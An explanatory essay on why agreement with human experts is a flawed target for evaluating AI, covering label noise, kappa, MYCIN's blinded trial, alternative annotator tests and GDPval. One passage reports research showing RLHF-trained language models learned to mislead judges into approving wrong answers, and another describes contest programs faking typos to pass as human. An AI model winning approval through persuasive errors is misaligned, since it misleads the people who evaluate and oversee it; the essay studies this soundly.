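# When matching human experts is the wrong evaluation target for AI systems

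## What a comparison with experts measures

Developers often evaluate AI systems by comparing their work with that of human experts. A program that reads chest X-rays gets a score for how often its findings match a radiologist's. A program that reviews research proposals gets a score for how often it prefers the proposals that experienced researchers preferred. The experts in the comparison are the reference population, and the answers recorded as correct in the test set are the reference labels. Very often these labels come from the reference population or from people with the same training. The score then measures how closely the system agrees with those people, so it measures correctness only to the extent that they are correct.

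*Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects* (Hripcsak and Wilcox, 2002) distinguishes three roles for experts in tests of medical software. Experts can do the task so that evaluators can pool their answers into reference labels. They can judge the system's output directly. Or they can be comparison subjects, whose scores are compared with the system's. A single study may use radiologists in all three roles, and readers cannot tell from the phrase "compared with radiologists" in an abstract which roles they had.

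### How a test set gets its labels

The cheapest method is to ask one expert per case, but then any mistake that expert makes goes into the label. Evaluators who can afford more ask several experts and either record the majority vote or use adjudication, in which the experts discuss a disputed case or a further expert decides it. Many studies combine these methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (2026), a test of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, three radiologists read every image separately, discussed their disagreements, and settled any that remained by a two-to-one vote.

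In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) directly measured how much the choice matters. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, and the researchers checked how well the panels reproduced each other's labels. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no agreement beyond chance. For fractures, alpha was 0.51 between single readers, 0.64 between the panels' majority votes and 0.74 after adjudication. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the figures were 0.23, 0.30 and 0.44. Adjudication by discussion did not always improve agreement. For nodules, alpha was 0.37 for the majority votes and 0.33 for the adjudicated labels.

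Individual cases from the same study show that adjudication can correct a mistaken majority but doesn't guarantee that two panels will agree. Most of one panel called a heart normal in size until the dissenting reader measured it against the width of the chest and convinced the others. On another image, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) advise treating an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

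The finished data set records little of this history. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers construct "ground truth", gives the example of a long-used collection of mushroom descriptions with labels from an Audubon Society field guide. Every species is labeled "edible" or "poisonous", including some whose edibility nobody knew, and the data no longer show which ones those were.

### Kappa

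Studies that use several experts usually report how far the experts agreed, and the usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and they differ on the other 3, so observed agreement is 17 out of 20, or 0.85. But one obstetrician says "abnormal" 30% of the time and the other 45%. If each had labeled the recordings at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 of the recordings and on "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55, a total of 0.52. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.85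 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. With more than two raters, the common practice is to average over all pairs.

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare conditions. Suppose two readers each flag one scan in a hundred as showing disease, and never the same one. They agree on 98% of scans but never on a case of disease, and their kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa can be modest even among specialists. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a comparison in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays. They disagreed on 22% of teeth, and their kappa was 0.56.

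A high kappa would not have shown that the specialists were right, though. Two doctors who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree whenever they make it. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that two diagnostic tests can agree and both be wrong.

### Three different targets

An evaluation that compares a system with experts may be after any of three properties.

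- **Indistinguishability**: judges cannot tell the system's output from an expert's.
- **Agreement**: the share of cases on which the system's answer equals the reference label.
- **True accuracy**: the share of cases on which the system's answer is in fact correct, whether or not anyone can observe this.

A single scan is enough to separate them. Five radiologists look at it for a tumour. Two report one and three report nothing, so the majority label is "no tumour". A later biopsy finds a tumour at that spot, but the people who build the test set never see the biopsy. Here is how three possible outputs fare:

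| The system's output | Passes for a radiologist's report? | Agrees with the label? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No tumour", in ordinary wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Tumour", in ordinary wording | Yes, two of the five wrote the same | No | Yes |
| "Tumour", with a probability for every pixel | No | No | Yes |

Only the wrong output earns credit for agreement. The difference between being indistinguishable from these radiologists and being accurate also grows over many scans of this kind. A system that imitated them faithfully would miss the tumour about three times in five. Anyone who knew the outcomes could easily pick out a system that found it every time, because no radiologist does so well.

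Split votes of this kind occur in real test sets. Elangovan and colleagues studied CheXpert, whose 500 test X-rays carry the majority label of five radiologists, with answers from three other radiologists for comparison. When the panel of five was close to unanimous, the other radiologists matched its label about 95% of the time. When the panel split three to two, they matched it 63% of the time, not far above a coin toss. The label is a poor test of skill on those images, so the lower match rate doesn't show that the three radiologists are less skilled at reading them.

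Medical regulators have long distinguished agreement from accuracy. The FDA reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of deciding whether a patient has a condition. When a study compares a new test with anything less, the FDA asks researchers to report percentages of agreement instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", the usual measures of diagnostic accuracy. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) applies the same rule to medical AI. Machine learning has been less careful about the distinction. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) observes that many benchmarks have confused agreement with true accuracy, which the paper calls "oracle accuracy".

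### Why experts became the yardstick

The practice of judging AI systems against experts began for good reasons. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, and its developers had to decide what counted as a right answer. *The Problem of Evaluation* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes two possible standards: what eventually turns out to be correct, or what an expert says when given the same information as the program. The first standard can mark reasonable advice as wrong, for example when MYCIN covers the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then isolates a rare fifth that no expert expected. Patient outcomes are also an unreliable guide, because some patients die under the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. So the team scored MYCIN's advice as correct whenever it matched the experts' advice, even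 when later events proved both wrong.

Advice can be sensible on the evidence and still turn out badly, so a single outcome is a harsh test of a decision. But if advice counts as right only when experts agree with it, the program can never be right where the experts are wrong. That hardly mattered when the aim was to reach the experts' level at all. The experts' level was lower than the team had assumed. They had hoped for 90% approval from specialists before clinical use, then found that infectious disease faculty got only 70–80% approval from their peers.

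Such methods met resistance even when they were widely used in medicine. In *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, a reply to Hripcsak and Wilcox, Miller (2002) accepts expert opinion only where no reliable external standard exists, and suggests following patients until objective criteria settle the diagnosis. That takes years and money, while an expert can read an image in minutes. Researchers seem to have chosen the faster, cheaper option. In 33 of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, the label was a human reading of the same image the system received.

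Machine learning engineers had their own practical reasons for comparing systems with human experts. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, Ng points out that people who do a task well can supply labels, explain the system's mistakes and give the team a realistic error rate to aim for. He adds that how skilled these people are matters little while the system is poor. If a system errs on 40% of cases, labels from a junior doctor who errs on 10% are about as useful as labels from an experienced doctor who errs on 5%.

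Agreement with the labels can differ from true accuracy only on mislabelled cases, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, the two scores are at most five points apart. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans with a yes-or-no question are mislabelled, and two weak systems make mistakes unrelated to the labelling errors. One is right on 600 scans and the other on 700. The weaker system agrees with 570 of the correct labels and, by making the same mistakes, with 20 of the incorrect ones, so it scores 59%. The other scores 68%. The ranking is right, the gap is nine points instead of ten, and both scores are clearly below expert level. Systems were this weak for most of the field's history, and agreement was an adequate measure of them.

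### What "better than experts" can mean

When a system's accuracy approaches that of experts, the result of the comparison depends on which experts are chosen. Ng describes an X-ray task with error rates of 15% for a person with only basic training, 10% for a junior doctor, 5% for an experienced doctor, and 2% for a small team of doctors who debate each image. A system with a 4% error rate would be more accurate than any of the individuals but less accurate than the team.

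Even within one panel of qualified experts there are at least three bars to clear. Each is a statement about true accuracy:

- A system is better than the **average expert** if its true accuracy exceeds the mean of the experts' individual accuracies. Xu and colleagues define this "average" person as an expert picked at random for each answer, and they show how to bound the accuracy of that person from the experts' disagreements alone, under certain assumptions.
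- It is better than the **best expert** if it exceeds the highest individual accuracy on the panel.
- It is better than the **panel vote** if it exceeds the accuracy of the majority answer.

The average expert, the best expert and the majority vote of a panel can differ widely in accuracy. If five radiologists are right on 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of scans, the average is 85% and the best is 95%. If their errors are also independent, so that one radiologist's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority vote is right on nearly 98%. A system at 90% is then "better than radiologists" only in the sense that it beats the average one, and a system at 96% is still less accurate than the vote. When experts tend to make the same mistakes, the vote loses much of this advantage and may even do worse than the best member. The best expert is also hard to identify without knowing the correct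 answers, because the person who agrees most with the panel's labels may only be its most typical member.

Many published claims that AI has beaten people are based on agreement with human labels, and true accuracy was never measured. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, reanalysed GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments in which ordinary annotators had marked emotions. Five people gave one comment five different responses, and "approval" became the consensus label because two of them had included it. A language model trained on such labels then matched the consensus better than 87% of the annotators did. In Kucharski's view, the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining answers, and had not shown a better grasp of what the commenters felt. Where people made the labels and score well below 100% against them, Ng recommends in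 *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* improving the labels before trying to beat the people.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 scans have wrong labels. A system that reads every scan correctly scores 95%, while one that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100% despite being right on only 950 scans. You can't tell from the scores alone that the first system is better. The FDA's guidance describes the same problem for diagnostic tests. When a new test agrees poorly with an old one, the new test may be worse or better, and there is no statistical way to tell which from the comparison alone. Comparison with experts worked well for systems that were plainly weaker than the experts, but it is unclear what the score means once a system may be more accurate than the people who made the labels.

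## Blind comparison: can judges tell the system from an expert?

The best-known test of indistinguishability is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the vague question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the judge tries to tell a person from a machine.

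Turing saw that the machine might have to hide what it does well. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be too slow and inaccurate. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes half a minute to add two five-digit numbers and gets an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing considered the objection that machines might think in ways very different from ours. He called it very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. This reply treats passing as sufficient evidence of thinking, and leaves open how to judge a capable machine that fails.

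### Indistinguishability as an engineering goal

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) argues that AI researchers should stop treating Turing's imitation game as a goal, partly because its experimental design is flawed. The test succeeds when judges find no difference, which can happen because the machine is good or because the judges asked poor questions. It also can't measure partial progress, since a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose.

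Hayes and Ford also object that the test rewards the wrong things. In the Loebner competition, a public contest based on Turing's game, the winning program sometimes faked a typo, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed, informative paragraphs. Hayes and Ford compare the effort to imitate humans with early attempts at flight. Copying birds made sense while nobody knew how flight worked, but progress came when engineers worked on lift, power and control separately and stopped caring whether the result looked like a bird.

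The argument against using a strict test of this kind to find the best system can be put in four steps:

1. A system passes only if judges do no better than chance at telling its work from an expert's.
2. If the system's work is visibly better than the expert's, judges can use the difference to tell them apart.
3. So a visibly better system fails, unless it hides its advantage.
4. An evaluation meant to find the best system should not fail one for being better.

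The argument depends mostly on step 2, which requires judges who can see the improvement and who know, or soon learn, that the better work tends to come from the machine. If judges can't see the improvement, the superior system passes, but so does one that only equals the experts. A strict test therefore either penalises an improvement or misses it. Step 4 is true only for some purposes. Someone building a simulated patient for medical training, for example, wants ordinary human behaviour, mistakes included, so indistinguishability is a sensible target.

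### MYCIN's blinded trial

Judges in a blind comparison can rate the work instead of guessing who wrote it, so the system can score higher than the experts. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a comparison of this kind for MYCIN, Stanford's antibiotic program.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten meningitis cases from hospital records that were difficult to diagnose. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford infectious disease faculty, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. All the prescribers except the treating doctors worked from the same written summary, which stopped before treatment began. The researchers standardized the format of the prescriptions, shuffled them, and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions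 who had published on meningitis. The specialists didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program. They first wrote their own treatment for each case, then rated every prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where a majority of evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
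|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. It is safer to conclude that, in their peers' judgment, the Stanford specialists and MYCIN were about equally good. MYCIN's score of 65% would look poor on its own, but it is meaningful because the human specialists went through the same procedure and averaged 55.5%.

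The evaluators disagreed so much that no prescriber could have satisfied all of them. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. In another case, most evaluators agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rejected it.

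The last column of the table is a check independent of the evaluators' opinions, because the laboratory eventually identified the pathogens. Faculty 5 had the lowest approval of any specialist but covered the pathogen in all ten cases, while Faculty 1 had the highest and missed one. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, but its drugs would have worked in all three. Coverage alone is an incomplete standard, because a doctor who prescribes everything will rarely miss. The treating physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Even so, the doctors ranked differently on effectiveness against the disease than on approval by eight leading specialists.

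### Tests that use the panel's own disagreement

Later researchers turned the idea of comparing the system with a typical expert into statistics that need no separate evaluators. In 2020, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed comparing a model's predictions with experts' labels in a way that allows for how much the experts differ from one another. In its simplest form such a ratio is

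discrepancy ratio = (average disagreement between the system and an expert) / (average disagreement between two experts)

A value of 1 means the system differs from the experts as much as they differ among themselves, and a lower value means it differs from them less than that. Daks and colleagues applied their measure to two medical imaging tasks and reported that their models exceeded even the best human experts in the data. On this measure, that can mean only that the models were closer to the experts as a group than any individual expert was.

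The alternative annotator test is a stricter procedure, with a yes-or-no verdict. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for researchers who want to know whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases, and it works by leaving out one annotator at a time:

1. Set one expert aside. On each case, work out what share of the remaining experts agree with the system, and what share agree with the expert set aside.
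2. Let ρ_system be the share of cases on which the system does at least as well as that expert, and ρ_expert the share on which the expert does at least as well as the system. Ties count towards both.
3. The system beats that expert if ρ_system > ρ_expert − ε by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for testing several experts.
4. Repeat for every expert. The system passes if it beats at least half of them.

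The margin ε accounts for the system's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers, so the system gets the most leeway when compared with experts, who cost the most. They tested six language models on ten annotated datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

They also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal system under this test always gives the panel's majority answer, and so is never further from the remaining experts than the expert set aside. It is therefore wrong whenever the majority is wrong. The simple discrepancy ratio also favors copying the majority. With three experts who err independently on 10% of yes-or-no cases, a system that is always right has an expected ratio of 0.56, and one that copies the majority vote has 0.50. If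 the experts err on 30% of cases, the figures are 0.71 and 0.50, although the copying system now gives the wrong answer on more than a fifth of cases.

### Why noisy panels set a lower bar

Both measures also become more lenient as the experts disagree more. Take a yes-or-no task with three experts who each err on a share e of cases and a system that errs on a share f, with all the errors independent. Then

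discrepancy ratio = (e + f − 2ef) / (2e(1 − e))

and the gap that the alternative annotator test compares with ε is

ρ_expert − ρ_system = (1 − 2e)(f − e)

The factor (1 − 2e) appears because the two remaining experts can disagree with each other or agree on a wrong answer. When they disagree, the system and the expert set aside tie, whatever they answered. When they agree on a wrong answer, giving that same answer beats giving the correct one. Both events become more common as e rises, so the difference in skill, f − e, has less effect on the result.

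A system that tosses a coin errs on half of all cases, and here is how it would fare:

| Each expert's error rate | How often two experts agree | Coin's discrepancy ratio | Coin's gap, compared with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 5.26 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.78 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 68% | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 58% | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 52% | 1.04 | 0.02 |

When the experts err on 20% of cases, a coin flip is already within the margin. Part of the change is legitimate, because a coin matches poor experts more closely than good ones. But the coin is still 30 percentage points less accurate than these experts.

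However, disagreement also makes the results noisier. Calderon and colleagues warn that a system is less likely to pass against a very inconsistent panel, because the test can't establish whether the system or the expert is closer to it. The coin would need thousands of cases to pass reliably at an expert error rate of 20%, but only a few hundred at 30%. Their simulations show that strong annotators make the test harder to pass, and they ask researchers to report how much the annotators agreed and to use a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

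Some users of the test have taken the warning seriously. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their company's literature search service, using two AI models to grade answers to medical questions. Three biomedical experts labelled a sample of the same answers, and both models beat all three experts on the test at ε = 0.2. But the mean kappa between two of the experts was only 0.48, and the panel's reliability fell below a minimum the researchers had set in advance. They declined to call either model an adequate judge and described the result as agreement with a noisy panel.

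Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a successor to the alternative annotator test, replace one human label per case with the system's and check whether the panel's internal agreement falls by more than a set margin. With three labels per case, the default margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

where agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. The leniency is explicit here, because the margin widens as the humans disagree. In simulations a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 and began to pass below that level, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

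The method seems to reward accuracy when the annotators are reliable. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on a set of photographs whose correct labels were available separately. The human annotators were right 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations that were at least as accurate as the humans, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues also say that no such test can detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators.

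The Statistical Turing Test, an earlier procedure that Omar and colleagues discuss, has almost literally the problem that Hayes and Ford described. It passes a system only if adding that system to the panel neither raises nor lowers agreement by much. A model that captures the experts' common judgement more consistently than a typical expert does will raise agreement, and it will fail if the increase is large enough. Omar and colleagues test only for a loss of agreement. In 49 of the 71 passes in their main experiment, the model had raised agreement.

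### Blind preference

Under these statistics, a system gets no credit for a correct answer that the panel rejects. Blind preference leaves more room for such answers. A judge sees the system's work next to an expert's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one. The judge can recognise that the system's answer is good even without having thought of it before.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI evaluation, applies this method to professional work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task calls for a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other members of the same occupation compared a professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons.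 OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Scores like these count ties as successes, so a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% would score 60% despite losing more often than it wins. The graders are also inconsistent, with two experts who graded the same pair of deliverables agreeing 71% of the time. If, leaving ties aside, every grader picked the better deliverable 80% of the time and their errors were independent, two graders would agree on 68% of pairs, close to the observed figure. A system whose work was better on every task would then win only 80% of its comparisons. Such random error pulls a win rate towards 50% and can hide part of a large lead, but the better system still comes out ahead, unlike in the agreement tests.

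Another way to test whether experts can still add anything is to ask them to improve the system's answer. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *HealthBench*, OpenAI's evaluation of health advice. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and a language model applied them. Some physicians wrote replies unaided, while others started from replies by AI models. On average, physicians improved on the replies of models released in 2024 but not on those of models from April 2025. Unaided physicians scored lower than the models.

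These results are evidence that the models had caught up with the physicians on this scoring system, but they don't establish that the models were better doctors. Physicians don't normally write long chat replies, and a checklist of desirable points favours replies that mention many of them. When a physician fails to improve a reply, it may contain nothing to correct, or the physician may have missed what was wrong with it.

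### When the judge cannot check the content

Blinding hides who wrote an answer, but fluent prose, confident wording and attractive layout can still influence the judge. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by putting all the prescriptions in one format. When Dorm and Vesterbacka asked experts to compare search results, they removed web addresses, document identifiers and publication dates that could have revealed which service had produced them. GDPval can't standardize appearance this way, because the look of a slide deck is part of the job. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on presentation and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a single win rate can combine quite different strengths.

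Persuasive errors are harder to deal with than good formatting. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Paid judges had three to ten minutes to assess each answer to a question about a long text or solution to a programming problem. After the training, judges approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

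The judges in that study had little time, and the readers among them were not specialists, so the figures don't apply directly to a lawyer reviewing a brief. Professionals with more time, or with help checking, should catch more errors. But the training had made the models better at winning approval without making them more accurate, and that would have looked like progress in a blind comparison. This risk is greatest where checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. An accountant can quickly see that a spreadsheet is badly organised, but may have to redo the calculation to find that a total is wrong.

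## Random error in expert panels

Judges who are not misled by fluent prose still make ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a faint shadow at the end of a long shift or clicking the wrong box. When these errors are independent of one another and of the system's errors, a short calculation gives their effect on agreement.

### The agreement formula

Take a task with two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". The system's true accuracy is a, and the reference labels are wrong on a share e of cases. Assume that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong. The system then agrees with the label in two situations:

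- Both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of cases.
- Both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e of cases. There is only one wrong answer to give, so they match.

Adding the two gives

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 0.1 + 0.8, or 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A system that is right on 90% of cases scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The same formula gives these expected scores:

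| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% | 58% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top row shows the highest score, 1 − e, that a system can be expected to reach if its errors are independent of the labels' errors. A system that scores higher on a large test set is probably repeating some of the labellers' mistakes. The limit can be very low when nobody has checked the labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the example of eight pictures that a program collected from the web as chihuahuas. Four of them show muffins, so a classifier that makes no mistakes scores 50%.

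The formula multiplies every difference in true accuracy between systems by 1 − 2e. A ten-point lead becomes an expected lead of eight points when 10% of labels are wrong, and two points when 40% are. The more accurate system still has the higher expected score as long as e is below one half. At one half, the labels contain no information and every system has an expected score of 50%, which is why Angluin and Laird assumed a lower error rate in their 1988 paper, a founding work on the subject.

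Toner and Storkey prove a version for any number of possible answers, provided every wrong label is equally likely. With ten possible answers, the ranking holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over nine options and the right one is still the most common. They wanted to help engineers decide when to stop training a model, and their result means engineers can often use its accuracy on imperfect labels to do so.

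Random error preserves the ranking of systems only on average, so a finite test set may still put two systems in the wrong order. When both systems answer the same cases, the number of cases needed to tell them apart grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The factor is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20%, and 25 at 40%.

### When independent errors change the ranking

The formula also assumes that labels are equally reliable on sick and healthy patients. Doctors tend to miss subtle disease more often than they report disease that isn't there, and this difference alone can reverse a ranking.

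Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The labelling doctors miss 25 of them at random and make no mistakes on the healthy ones, so only 2.5% of the labels are wrong. System A finds all 100 sick patients but raises 30 false alarms, so it is right on 970 cases. System B finds 60 and raises no false alarms, so it is right on 960. Now score them against the labels:

| | Correct | Agrees with label: sick patients | Agrees with label: healthy patients | Agreement |
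|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 97% | 75 | 870 | 94.5% |
| System B | 96% | 55 | 900 | 95.5% |

System B scores higher than System A even though it is less accurate. System B gets credit for 10 patients whom it and the doctors independently missed, while System A loses credit for 25 patients whom it diagnosed correctly.

A weaker guarantee does hold. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels also has the highest possible true accuracy. The main condition is that experts label each kind of case correctly more often than they give it any one wrong label. In the example, a perfect system would score 97.5% and beat both. But the proof concerns the best possible classifier, and most evaluations compare systems that fall short of it.

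### How wrong can the labels be?

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) checked MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two collections that many researchers use to train and test medical AI. Each contains hundreds of thousands of X-rays, too many for radiologists to label afresh, so software labelled them by searching radiologists' existing reports for the names of diseases. The software sometimes misread a report, as when it labelled one patient's image "pneumonia" although the report had ruled pneumonia out.

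Two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. Individually, they accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. They accepted at least three quarters of the "no finding" labels but only 15% to 40% of the "lung cancer" labels. A system that correctly reported no cancer on the images whose "lung cancer" labels were rejected would be marked wrong on each one.

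The sample has equal numbers of each label, however common the label is, so these figures are not the error rates of the whole collections. The two reviewers disagreed on about 20% of the images, usually because one accepted the finding and the other saw nothing or couldn't make it out. If they made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong on about 11% of images, which is too low to explain why they rejected about half the labels. When at least one reviewer rejected the label, the original report was consistent with the reviewers' view on 61 of 71 images in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert. So most of the errors came from the software's reading of the reports, and the original radiologists could not have prevented them by examining the images more carefully.

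### Why a weak model can match doctors on disputed cases

Radiologists labelled CheXpert's 500 test images directly, so those labels escape the software's mistakes. They are still much less reliable on some images than on others. Elangovan and colleagues analyse the difference with a simple model that treats each expert's answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If a share p of the panel voted for the majority label, another expert with the same training has probability p of choosing it too. Over N such cases,

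expected accuracy = p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N)

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the panel's majority label. When a panel splits three to two on an image, a radiologist has a 60% chance of matching that label. A radiologist who reads 100 such images has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching 80 or more labels. On images where the chance of matching each label is 90%, the chance of matching 80 or more is 99%.

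A coin toss matches half of all yes-or-no labels on average, however the panel splits. A trained radiologist should therefore beat the coin by nearly 50 percentage points on images where the panel is unanimous, but by only 10 on images where it splits three to two. On those split images, a model with little skill can score almost as well as the doctors. In the extreme case, where two doctors give opposite answers, any answer matches one of them.

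Elangovan and colleagues tested this on CheXpert by comparing three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models with the five-radiologist majority. The pattern is clearest for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The figures are shares of images on which the answer matched the label:

| Vote of the five radiologists | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
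| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The models trail the radiologists by 26 points on unanimous images but by only 5 and 7 points on the most disputed ones, mostly because the radiologists score much lower on those.

Medical papers often report a different measure, F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a reader's positive findings that the labels confirm, and recall is the share of labelled positives that the reader finds. If a share m of cases have a positive label, the coin model gives

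expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

F1 depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose an expert matches the majority label 90% of the time, for both positive and negative cases. Expected F1 is 0.90 if half the cases are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. Among 1,000 patients at that last rate, the expert finds 9 of the 10 labelled positives but also reports disease in 99 others. A low F1 for doctors on a rare disease therefore doesn't mean they are poor at detecting it, and matching that F1 is only weak evidence of a model's skill.

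On the 50 disputed images of support devices, the models had F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.74, higher than the radiologists' 0.72. But 58% of those images had a positive label, so a program with no expertise could also beat the radiologists by answering "yes" every time, which would score 0.73.

Overall averages can hide the same effect. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had nearly the same F1 over all 500 images, 0.66 and 0.68. On the unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because only about 6 of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. The support-device result is stronger evidence, because nearly half of its 345 unanimous images were positive.

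Disputed cases also make it harder to compare models. Elangovan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 appeared slightly better than Gemini 3 on X-rays where the experts split three to two, and clearly worse on unanimous ones. With more data, the models' ranking can stay the same while the gaps between their scores shrink, as the agreement formula predicts. The researchers also scored four language models on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On one version of it, the scores ranged from 69% to 89% across 5,759 unanimous items and from 50% to 61% across 1,599 disputed ones, with the four models in the same order on both.

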